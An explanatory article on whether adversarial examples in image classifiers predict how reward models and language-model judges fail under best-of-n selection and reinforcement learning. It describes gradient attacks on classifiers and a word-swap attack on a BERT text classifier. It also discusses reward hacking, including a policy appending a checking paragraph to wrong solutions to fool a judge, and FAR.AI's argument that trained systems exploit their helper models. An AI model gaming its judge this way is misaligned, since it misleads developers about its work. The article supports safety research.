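# Adversarial examples in classifiers as a model for AI judges under optimization

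## How accurate classifiers fail on inputs searched to fool them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has found by searching for ways to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The term comes from research on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Even when a classifier labels 95 of every 100 new photographs correctly, a computer can find a slightly altered copy of nearly every photograph that the classifier labels wrongly. The alterations are often too small for a person to notice. Researchers have worked on this weakness since 2013 and have reduced it considerably, but they haven't eliminated it.

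AI developers now also use learned models to grade the outputs of other AI systems. A judge is any learned model that scores or accepts outputs such as essays, proofs or computer programs, and the policy is the model that produces those outputs. Developers either train the policy to score well or draw many outputs from it and keep the one with the highest score. Either process yields an optimized output. But developers mostly test their judges on ordinary outputs, and if image classifiers are a guide, good results on those tests give little assurance about optimized outputs. Researchers disagree about whether the comparison holds, and their disagreement depends on details of what happened with classifiers.

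### Clean and adversarial accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly when the inputs were held out of training and nobody chose them to fool the classifier. For a classifier f and test inputs x₁ to x_N with correct labels y₁ to y_N, it is the fraction of inputs for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ.

Adversarial accuracy is an average over the same test inputs, but each input counts as 1 only if f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every change δ in some set Δ of allowed changes, and as 0 if any δ in Δ causes an error. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition, under the name "robust accuracy", for a public leaderboard of image classifiers.

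Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories such as cat, frog and ship. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. The usual set Δ for these images is defined by a perturbation bound, a limit on how far an input may change. The standard bound is 8/255 of the brightness range, so each of the 3,072 values may go up or down by at most 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The bound stands in for "changes that leave the right answer the same", since a photograph of a frog should still show a frog if no value shifts by more than about 3% of the range.

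Each value can take up to 17 settings, so even this small bound allows up to 17 to the power 3,072 variants of a single photograph, a number with about 3,780 digits. A classifier could be wrong on so small a fraction of these that random sampling would practically never find an error. If every photograph had some of these misclassified variants, adversarial accuracy would still be zero, so the two measurements can differ completely and both be correct.

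Nobody can check all the variants one by one, and Croce and colleagues note that computing adversarial accuracy exactly is intractable in general, even for some very small networks. Researchers instead run an attack, which is a search for a δ that makes the classifier fail. Finding one proves a failure, but not finding one doesn't rule failure out, because a better attack might have succeeded. Published figures for adversarial accuracy are therefore upper bounds, and they tend to fall as attacks improve.

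A classifier's accuracy on adversarial inputs also depends on the threat model, which specifies what the search may change, what information about the model it may use and how much computation it may spend. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack, then tested it under several threat models with the same bound of 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%. A search with full access to the network's internals reduced accuracy to 56.1% in one step, 50.0% in seven steps and 45.8% in twenty. When they instead ran the seven-step search on a separately trained copy and showed the altered images to the original network, its accuracy was 64.2%. It was 86.0% when the copy had not been trained to resist attack.

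### Why a search differs from noise

A simple calculation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows how tiny changes can add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". There are 3,072 input values, and each weight has size 0.05, some positive and some negative. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so the bound on each change is 8/255, or about 0.031.

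Someone who wants to lower the score can look at the weights and push every value in the direction that hurts: down by 0.031 where the weight is positive, up by 0.031 where it is negative. Each push lowers the score by 0.031 × 0.05, about 0.0016, which is negligible. But all 3,072 pushes act in the same direction, and together they lower the score by

3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 4.8.

Now let a coin toss decide the direction of each push. The individual effects are just as large, but about half of them raise the score and half lower it, and they nearly cancel. What remains is typically of the size of the square root of 3,072, about 55, times the effect of one push:

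√3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 0.09.

Suppose the classifier converts scores into probabilities with the logistic function and gives a photograph of a cat a score of 2.4, which is 92% confidence in "cat". Random changes typically leave the confidence between 91% and 92%. The aligned changes take the score to −2.4, which is 92% confidence in "dog". For random changes to lower the score that far, the coin tosses would have to come out about 55 standard deviations from their average, which practically never happens.

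Aligned changes to an input affect the classifier's output more than random changes do, by a factor equal to the square root of the number of input values. That factor would be 10 for 100 values and 1,000 for a million. A classifier that is very stable under noise can therefore be very unstable under search, and testing it with more and more noise will not reveal this instability.

Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed the effect on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Aligned changes of a quarter of the brightness range per pixel raised the error rate to 99%. The changes were visible but did not make the digits hard to read. They also tested noise as a remedy for a neural network that read handwritten digits and got 89.4% of adversarial examples wrong. Training the same kind of network on randomly disturbed images left that figure between 86%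 and 90%, while training on images altered by search reduced it to 17.9%.

The linear example explains well why search beats noise, since random changes tend to cancel out, but a deep network does not exactly add up equal effects from each small change as the example does. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by tracing a network's exact behaviour along the line from an input to its adversarial example, and found that the network was less linear in that direction than in random directions.

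### Attacks and defences since 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the phrase "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took correctly labelled images and used a numerical optimizer to look for the smallest change to each that would produce a chosen wrong label. They succeeded on every network and image they tried. On handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hard for a person to read, but accuracy was still 51%. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the effect was hard to dismiss as a quirk of one training run.

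A year later Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow optimizer with a single step. Training a network requires computing how its error changes with each of its weights. The same calculation, applied to the input, shows which direction to move each pixel to increase the error. Their method moves every pixel in that direction by the full amount the bound allows. One network for CIFAR-10 images misclassified 87% of the altered images, with an average confidence of about 97% in its wrong labels.

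Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula. The attacker looks for the allowed change δ that makes the error largest, and the developer looks for network weights that make this largest error as small as possible:

minimize over weights θ the average, over (x, y), of the maximum over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y),

where L measures the error. In practice the developer alternates between the two problems, searching out bad versions of the training images and then training the network to label them correctly. This is adversarial training. For the search they used many small steps in the direction of rising error, returning to the allowed range whenever a step went outside it. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that it nearly always ended at a similar level of error. That was some evidence that the method finds failures about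 as bad as any gradient-based search would find. It also explains why training against it gave protection that lasted, where training against one-step attacks with larger bounds did not.

Undefended classifiers lose most of their accuracy on adversarial inputs. Mądry and colleagues tested a digit classifier whose accuracy fell from 99.2% on clean images to 6.4% under the one-step attack. Croce and colleagues tested an undefended CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell from 94.78% on clean images to 0.0% on adversarial ones.

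Many defences did little better once someone attacked them competently. Croce and colleagues' RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each run on the images that withstood the earlier ones. Two defences near the bottom of the leaderboard, both from leading conferences, have clean accuracies of 93.79% and 89.16% but adversarial accuracies of 0.26% and 0.28%. A third defence had an adversarial accuracy of 52.4% according to its inventors. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and restarting one of the four attacks thirty times lowered it to 7.4%.

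Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who has broken many defences against adversarial examples, described one in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. It had appeared at a leading security conference and had 92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Carlini ran the attack included in the defence's own code, accuracy rose. A working attack should lower accuracy, so Carlini reversed the direction of the attack's steps by changing one character, and accuracy fell to 5%. Image classifiers are an easy case to check, because anyone who can train one can compute the gradients needed to attack it. By Carlini's count, the field had produced more than nine thousand papers by then, yet reviewers were still accepting defences that failed a basic test.

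Text classifiers have the same weakness, although a search has to replace, add or delete whole words or characters, whereas it can shift a pixel by 3%. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin and colleagues (2019) attacked a classifier, built on the language model BERT, that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Their search found the words that most affected the label and replaced them with near-synonyms until the label changed. Changing about 6% of the words cut accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%, though researchers disagree about whether such swaps always preserve the meaning.

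### Image classifiers in 2026

Adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen well above zero. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed the 98 defended models that RobustBench lists for this dataset at the 8/255 perturbation bound. The most robust has 75.28% adversarial accuracy, so it still fails on about a quarter of attacked images. It also gives up some accuracy on ordinary images, with 93.6% clean accuracy compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model. The defended model comes from Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), who in *MeanSparse* took the previous record holder, with 73.71% adversarial accuracy, and added a filter that flattens small variations in the network's internal signals.

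| CIFAR-10 model, bound of 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0.0% | Croce and colleagues |
| Network of Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% | Croce and colleagues |
| Leaderboard's best in 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | Croce and colleagues |
| Leaderboard's best in 2026 (a 2024 model) | 93.6% | 75.28% | RobustBench, as listed by Bunzel |
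| Distance-based classifier, 2026 | 91.9% | 76.4% | Wang |

The last row, from Wang's *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), is not quite comparable with the rest. Wang replaced the final layer of an existing defended model with one that assigns an image to the category whose typical internal representation is nearest. Part of the new layer gives little useful gradient information to attacks that rely on it, so Wang designed attacks to get around this. Under the same attacks, the original model scores 74.1%, slightly above its leaderboard figure, so the new layer adds 2.3 points. Wang devised both the defence and its test, and given how other defences have fared, the figure should count as provisional until someone else has tried to break the defence. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) confirms that AutoAttack remains the standard test.

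More computing power alone seems unlikely to make classifiers fully robust to adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% accuracy on adversarial images. Reaching that level with existing methods would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they estimate would keep 25,000 top-end chips busy for 3,000 years.

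They then ran a small study in which people looked at the attacked images that had fooled their best network. People judged that about 10% of all attacked images no longer matched their original label, and human accuracy was near 90%. An attack within the 8/255 bound can therefore sometimes change the right answer, which the bound is meant to prevent. Some of the remaining errors counted as failures are on images that really have changed, so a sensible target is nearer 90% than 100%. The best models are still some 14 points short of that, on a task that people find easy.

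### Judges and how policies optimize against them

A reward model is a network trained on preferences or labels to give an output a numerical score. Developers commonly start from a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that returns a single number. They collect pairs of outputs written for the same prompt, ask people which output in each pair is better, and adjust the network so that the preferred output tends to score higher. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers output a to output b is 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), where r is the score. A one-point lead therefore corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead to a 95% chance. Other reward models are trained on labels, such as whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. For a preference-based model, the closest equivalent of clean accuracy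 is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred output gets the higher score. The network returns a score for any text, including text unlike anything that people compared.

A language-model judge is a language model that grades an output by reading it, as a human marker would. The developer writes a prompt containing the task, the output and usually some instructions on what to look for. The model replies with a mark, a choice between two outputs, or a plain accept or reject, and may write out its reasoning first. Some language-model judges are general-purpose models with no special training in grading, while others have been trained further on examples of it. Their criteria are written in ordinary words, so a developer can change them quickly, whereas changing what a reward model rewards means collecting new data and training again. To measure how good either kind of judge is, a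 developer needs gold labels, which are trusted verdicts on the same outputs, kept hidden from the judge. These may come from experts, a program's tests or a known answer to a problem.

Best-of-n is the simplest way to optimize against a judge. The policy produces n outputs for the same prompt, the judge scores them all, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged but makes rare, high-scoring outputs more likely to be selected. Suppose one output in a thousand is wrong in a way that earns it a higher score than any other. The chance of selecting such an output is 0.1% with a single draw, 1.6% with n = 16, and 63% with n = 1,000. The same probabilities apply if the rare output is instead an excellent answer that the judge correctly ranks first.

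Reinforcement learning against a judge changes the policy itself. The policy writes outputs for a batch of prompts, the judge scores them, and the training program adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle repeats, often thousands of times, and each round starts from the updated policy. The program usually needs only the judge's scores, not its internals. To keep the policy from straying too far, many developers subtract a penalty from the score in proportion to the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the original policy. KL divergence also allows a rough comparison with best-of-n, for which it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. That comes to 1.8 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Even many draws therefore move the outputs only a limited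 distance, while reinforcement learning has no such limit unless the developer sets one.

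## The case that AI judges inherit the gap

AI safety researchers worried about learned judges well before developers used them widely. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of ways AI systems might cause accidents, discusses reward hacking, or earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for not seeing any mess could close its eyes. One of the causes the survey lists applies specifically to learned judges. Some goals are too abstract to program directly, so a designer may have to train a neural network to recognize them, and neural networks can be fooled by adversarial examples. A network with many inputs may be open to hacking if its scores are far too high along even one direction in its input space.

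The survey describes the system in training as having "an adversarial relationship with its reward function". This is true even without malice, because the system changes in whatever way raises its score while the reward function stays fixed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training AI on learned rewards, also traces some reward hacking to adversarial inputs. However, it notes that an agent can only show the reward model situations it can bring about, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can set every pixel.

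Interpretability researchers have run searches without that restriction, letting an optimizer change the pixels of an image until a classifier's score for some breed of dog is as high as possible. The result looks more like a Dalmatian than random noise does, but nobody would take it for a photograph of a dog. Some alignment researchers expect a heavily optimized reward model to favour outputs of the same kind. Training data cover a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, and a function that fits those data well will probably give some strange input a higher score than any real dog. Flawless human labels would not solve this problem, because the top-scoring input will be a good one only if the network is roughly right everywhere, including in regions where nobody has labelled anything.

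Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that when policies can choose at random among their options, a useful proxy is practically always hackable unless it is a rescaled copy of the true reward. Suppose three answers have true values of 0, 2 and 3, and a judge scores them 0, 1 and 3. A policy that always gives the middle answer has an average score of 1 and an average true value of 2. If it switches to giving the worst answer 60% of the time and the best one 40% of the time, its average score rises to 1.2 and its average true value falls to 1.2. So raising the score can lower the true value even when the judge ranks every pair of answers correctly. The policy with the highest possible score still always gives the best answer, but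 the theorem doesn't establish which policies training will produce along the way.

The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the more modest claim that accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee a good result, because the reward model must also be reliable in the parts of the output space that optimization leads to.

### FAR.AI's argument about helper models

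*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI, applies this reasoning to most of the field's plans for making AI safe. It distinguishes the main system, which acts in the world, from helper systems that developers use to train or check it.

The first premise is that all current machine-learning systems that do anything non-trivial are exploitable. By 2023 researchers had successfully attacked image classifiers, language models, robot controllers and superhuman Go programs. FAR.AI knew of no such system that had withstood a well-resourced attack, and it divided defences into those already broken and those nobody had yet tried hard to break. It conceded that the same could be said of most software, but taking over a major operating system remotely has become difficult, while exploiting a learned model is often easy. Making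 models more robust also seemed to make them less accurate. DensePure, a leading defence of 2022, labelled 84% of ordinary images correctly on the ImageNet benchmark, a level that undefended networks had reached four years earlier. If that trade-off is fundamental, the most capable systems at any given time may be especially vulnerable.

The second premise is that most alignment schemes rely on helpers, such as a reward model that stands in for a human rater. The third is that when a helper supplies the training signal, as FAR.AI argued, "exploiting the helper is part of the training objective of the main system". The main system does not have to be clever or intend anything, because the adversary may be just the training algorithm. Many programs that generate adversarial examples are far simpler than the networks they fool. FAR.AI concluded that the main system should be expected to exploit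 its helpers, and that these schemes will fail if it does.

FAR.AI rated five kinds of scheme by how much ability and incentive the main system would have to exploit the helper. Scalable oversight uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone, for instance by having two systems debate. Imitation learning trains a system to copy demonstrations. In imitative amplification, a model trained by imitation answers harder questions by consulting copies of itself, and a new model learns to imitate the result. An auditing tool tests or inspects a system without training it.

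| Scheme | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tool | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings are FAR.AI's subjective estimates, not based on measurements. They weight incentive heavily. Imitative amplification has the highest rating for ability, since a model may have detailed information about its own weaknesses, but its overall risk is lower than that of reinforcement learning because the model has an incentive to avoid questions that would make its copies fail. Auditing tools have a medium rating for incentive even though they give no training signal. A developer who has spent a lot on a system is unlikely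 to discard it after one failed check, and will probably adjust the training and try again. Repeating this often enough also optimizes the system against the check.

FAR.AI gave a 20% probability that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, 45% that they would do so afterwards and 35% that they never would. It set a low bar, counting the problem as solved if nobody could in practice exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. It granted that people can correct a reward model during training, but thought the main system might find exploits faster than people could respond.

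The first premise generalizes from deliberate attacks, often by people with full access to the model. These attacks are good evidence that judges have errors, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training will find them. FAR.AI observed that even continually updated reward models give high scores to some gibberish, so developers need the KL penalty to keep the policy from producing it.

### The objection to optimizing a grader's output

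Some alignment researchers think it is a mistake to design an AI to seek high ratings from a judge, however good the judge is. They imagine an AI in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates each plan by how many diamonds it would produce. If the actor aims only for a high rating, it isn't aiming for diamonds. Some plans get high ratings because they would produce many diamonds, but others get even higher ratings because they exploit a mistake in the grader, so searching for the highest-rated plan means searching for inputs that fool the grader. The more plans the actor considers, the more strongly it selects for overestimates, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

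The proponents illustrate this with two imaginary children. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard, and the other wants to work hard. At first they behave alike. As the first child gets cleverer, he discovers and starts to use ways of influencing his mother's ratings that have nothing to do with work. The second child could make the same discoveries but would have no use for them.

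The proponents conclude that developers should avoid such designs altogether. To make a grader safe, developers would have to protect it against a search they had set up themselves. The argument's main advocate, again giving a personal judgement, was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor.

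Critics replied that any useful planner has to choose among options by some internal evaluation, as human brains arguably do. Giving an AI good values of its own would then only move the problem, because a capable planner whose values were slightly wrong would find plans that satisfied those wrong values. They also doubted that developers would give up searching for high-scoring plans if such searches worked well.

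The advocate answered that using an evaluation is different from trying to make it come out high. Someone who thinks of three plans for an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is not looking for a plan that would trick them into expecting fun, and they would reject such a plan if they noticed the trick. An agent that cares about diamonds can make mistakes, but it has a reason to avoid ways of thinking that are likely to mislead it, whereas an agent that cares about ratings has a reason to seek them out. The difference is real, but it only helps if developers can instil the right values to begin with, and the critics thought that this could go wrong in much the same way as building a grader.

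The argument covers less of current practice than it might seem to, because it concerns what a finished system is trying to achieve. Its advocate explicitly excluded the use of scores to train a system. A policy that earned high scores in training by writing correct proofs may have learned to write correct proofs without learning to pursue high scores. Best-of-n sampling fits the argument better, because it favors outputs that the judge overrates, whatever the policy's aims are.

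### Features that predict the label but break under search

All these arguments assume that judges have errors that a search can find. Researchers have several explanations for why classifiers have such errors, and each applies to judges only under certain conditions.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced adversarial examples to patterns in the data that really do predict the right answer. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker picks the most damaging allowed change to each input:

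average over (x, y) of the minimum over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) > 0.

A fragile (or "non-robust") feature helps a classifier predict the correct label on ordinary inputs, but small adversarial changes to the input can make it useless or misleading. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the network learns fragile features along with robust ones.

They tested this by building a training set that looked entirely mislabelled. They changed each CIFAR-10 training photograph imperceptibly until a standard network put it in a chosen category, then stored it with that label, so a photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It was right 63.3% of the time when they had chosen the labels at random, and 43.7% of the time when they had given each category one fixed wrong label, so that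 everything visible in the images pointed to a wrong answer. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The imperceptible changes must therefore have carried real information about the categories.

They also built the reverse, a training set limited to the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on those images produced a network with good accuracy on both clean and adversarial images, which suggests that the vulnerability comes partly from the data. Networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile features, which helps explain why an image that fools one network often fools another.

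*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges this account, disputing that fragile features are genuinely useful. It points out that the original experiments extracted these features from networks trained on labels. Ilyas and colleagues themselves acknowledge that some adversarial examples have other causes.

This explanation applies to a judge only if the judge's training data contains a feature that correlates with good outputs and the policy can produce that feature without improving its outputs. Suppose half of all solutions are correct, and 80% of the correct ones but only 20% of the wrong ones end with a paragraph that checks the result. A judge that accepts exactly the solutions that end this way has 80% clean accuracy and a 20% false-positive rate. If the policy learns to add such a paragraph to every solution without solving any more problems, the judge accepts every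 output. Its false-positive rate rises to 100%, and the judge–truth gap is 50 percentage points. An attacker could do more damage by also deleting the paragraph from correct solutions, but training a policy to score well doesn't reward that.

Reward models seem to meet both conditions. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports that they memorize dataset-specific shortcuts, which can inflate their test scores. It proposes testing them on data far from the training set, such as data from users or response models absent from that set. Reward models can also reverse their preferences after changes that preserve meaning, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) attributes these reversals to fragile features of this kind. The case is less clear for a language-model judge that was not trained to grade, because it had no graded examples to learn such shortcuts from. It could still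 have learned similar associations from its training text.

If judges share fragile features, checking one with another will help less than developers might hope. An output that exploits a shortcut in the first judge could also work on the second, for the same reason that adversarial images transfer between networks.

### Small error rates and nearby errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that adversarial examples are about as close to the original input as classifiers' error rates under random noise would predict. Random noise as weak as a typical attack hardly ever causes an error, but much stronger noise does, and the rate of those errors indicates how close the nearest error is to the original input.

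For a linear classifier the relationship is exact. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each input value and μ the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. The distance from the original image to the nearest error is then

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share μ of the curve below it. For an error rate of 1% that point is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. Noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image typically lie much further away, at about 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54. An error rate of 1% at a distance of 5.54 therefore implies an error more than 20 times closer. Lowering the error rate helps surprisingly little. If it fell from 1% to one in a million, the nearest error would only move from 0.23 to 0.48.

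Real networks followed the formula fairly closely. For example, when Ford and colleagues added noise to a photograph of a panda, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies as a kind of poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search that accepted any wrong label found an error at only 0.024. A related theorem holds for every classifier, linear or not. If a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error.

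Applying the formula to a judge requires a measure of distance between outputs and a way to vary an output at random that behaves like noise on an image. The right verdict must also stay the same as the output varies, as Ford and colleagues assume it does for noisy images. Text fits these conditions badly because changing one symbol can make a correct proof wrong, so the numbers for images don't apply to text.

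A simpler point carries over to AI judges without the geometry. Drawing many outputs, as in best-of-n, makes a judge's rare mistakes likely to turn up, so an error rate that looks small in an ordinary test can still be high enough for a search to find those mistakes.

### How much a network accepts

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each category. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until an undefended CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% confident in a chosen category. The resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas real photographs of one category varied along only 10 to 20. Because the network's "cat" category extends in nearly every direction, any picture is close to one that the network confidently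 calls a cat.

If this account is right, more robust networks should have smaller categories. The researchers found this correlation across 18 networks, but even the most robust ones accepted with high confidence a far larger range of images than people would.

Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a written description and so resembles a judge more than a classifier does. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 for a vague description such as "an image of a cat", and random noise scores about 0.25. The search produced images that scored at least 0.6, even for a string of meaningless letters, and the images for that string varied along just as many dimensions. They take their results as a warning for alignment in general, where developers want good behaviour across an enormous range of possible texts and images.

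The same explanation would apply to a judge of written work if the texts it confidently accepts far outnumber the good ones. This is plausible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments) allows about 10²³⁴⁹ texts of 500 tokens, and people can label only a tiny share of them. But a policy that starts as a competent language model would rarely write most of those texts, so the judge's errors on them matter only if optimization makes the policy produce them.

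## The case that the comparison misleads

Critics of the comparison accept that a determined attacker could find some of a judge's errors, but they doubt that training a policy, or picking the best of several outputs, amounts to such an attack. The usual attack on an image classifier differs from the usual ways of optimizing against a judge in nearly every way that affects how many errors a search finds.

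| | Attack on an image classifier | Optimization against a judge |
|---|---|---|
| What the search varies | The pixel values of one photograph | Which output the developer keeps (best-of-n), or the policy's weights (reinforcement learning) |
| What stays fixed | The classifier and the photograph's correct label | The prompts and, between updates, the judge; the quality of the output can change |
| What limits the search | A perturbation bound such as 8/255, and computing time | What the policy is likely to write, the number of draws or training steps, and often a KL penalty |
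| What information the search receives | Usually the gradient, which shows how each pixel value affects the error | Usually one score or verdict per finished output |
| Who supplies the true label | People labelled the original photograph, and their label still applies after a small change | Nobody, until an expert, a program's tests or a known answer provides a gold label for the new output |
| Whether the defender can respond | No, the network is final before the attack starts | Yes, the developer can label new outputs, retrain the judge or stop early |

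FAR.AI conceded part of this in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, which describes image classification as "a poor proxy for transformative AI" and perturbation bounds as a limited threat model. But it wanted researchers to test stronger systems under more realistic conditions, because real attackers can do more than a bound allows. The critics, by contrast, think most of the differences in the table make a judge's position easier than a classifier's.

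### A higher score can mean a better answer

An attack within the perturbation bound almost never changes an input's correct label, so if it changes a classifier's correct answer, the new answer is nearly always an error. Optimization against a judge replaces one output with another, and the new output may deserve its higher score. A rise in the judge's scores is therefore not enough to tell whether the outputs have improved or the judge is scoring them wrongly.

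Suppose an output's score is s = q + e, where q is its true quality and e is the judge's error. An attack on a classifier holds the equivalent of q constant, so it changes the score only through e. Optimizing against a judge can change both, and the split depends on how much outputs vary in quality and how much the judge's errors vary. If q and e are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, then quality accounts on average for 2²/(2² + 1²), or 80%, of a high-scoring output's lead over the average score. The best-scoring of 16 outputs scores about 4 points above average, of which 3.2 points are quality and 0.8 are error. The judge overrates the selected output, as the optimizer's curse predicts, but the output is still much better than a typical one.

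The normal distribution matters a great deal, because if a few outputs receive enormous scores they don't deserve, picking the highest-scoring of very many draws will mostly find those. The split also depends on which kind of improvement is easier for the policy. A policy that already solves half of its problems produces plenty of correct solutions for training to reinforce, while an exploit might turn up once in ten thousand outputs. But on problems the policy can't solve, there are no correct solutions to reinforce, and an exploit may be the only thing that raises the score.

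### Policies mostly write meaningful text

A policy can rewrite an entire answer, whereas an attacker on an image classifier may shift each pixel by only 3% of the brightness range. But the policy's own probabilities also restrict its search, because it starts out as a language model, which gives nearly all its probability to meaningful text. The judge learned from text that people or language models wrote, so it should be most reliable on such text, and its largest errors are probably on strings that nobody would write. If optimization keeps the policy near its starting point, most of the judge's errors will never come up.

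For best-of-n, this restriction is exact, because picking from n draws can't make any kind of output more than n times as likely. If a policy writes a certain kind of overrated gibberish once in a billion outputs, best-of-1,000 will return it at most about once in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, though a penalty on KL divergence can act as a rough equivalent of the perturbation bound.

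Attacked photographs look ordinary to people, but statistically they are extremely unusual, because chance would almost never align so many tiny changes. An output drawn from a policy is not unusual in this way, so a classifier's failures on attacked photographs are weak evidence of how a judge will do on such outputs.

This argument is much stronger against nonsense than against fluent mistakes. A wrong solution that ends with an unnecessary paragraph of checking is still meaningful, and a judge may well overrate it. Some of what a policy is likely to write is also not close to what people have labelled. A policy that gets better at mathematics will write long arguments unlike any in the judge's training data, and they may all be meaningful.

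### Training is a weaker search than a direct attack

An attacker can learn how a classifier's error responds to each of the 3,072 values in a small photograph with one gradient computation. An attacker who saw only the classifier's scores would need 3,073 queries to estimate the same thing, one for the original image and one for each value changed on its own. Reinforcement learning usually provides even less information about how to change an output, because there is only one score for each finished output and words can't be changed by small amounts as pixel values can.

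Training also reinforces only outputs that the policy has produced and others like them. Suppose a training run involves 10 million outputs. An exploit with a probability of one in 100,000 per output will appear about a hundred times, so training can reinforce it. An exploit with a probability of one in a trillion has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing even once, so training would almost certainly miss it, even though the judge would overrate it just as badly.

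A judge could therefore have many errors that a gradient-based attack would find in seconds but ordinary training would never encounter. In that case, a developer would need to measure how often the judge is wrong about the outputs that training produces, rather than its adversarial accuracy. That error rate could be far lower than the rate under attack.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* distinguishes three levels of access to a judge. An attacker with black-box access has only a general idea of how the judge might work. Gray-box access also lets the attacker submit inputs and see the results, and white-box access includes the judge's weights and code. A policy in training has something close to gray-box access. But FAR.AI warned against relying on secrecy to protect a judge. Human researchers have carried out many successful attacks with only black-box access,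 and a very capable AI system might be more inventive.

The calculation with rare exploits also assumes that the policy has to produce the whole exploit at once. Suppose an exploit has ten parts, each of which appears independently in 10% of outputs. All ten will appear together about once in 10 billion outputs. If the judge gives no credit for fewer than ten, training is very unlikely to find the exploit. But if each part raises the score a little by itself, training can make each one common, and outputs with all ten will soon become common too. Whether a series of small, rewarded steps leads to an exploit therefore matters more than how rare the exploit is at the start.

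### Developers can correct the judge

A robustness benchmark tests a finished classifier against the worst case, whereas developers can keep updating a judge. They can collect outputs from the current policy at intervals, ask people to label them, and retrain the judge on the results. The judge then only has to be accurate about what the policy writes until the next update, rather than about everything that anyone could write.

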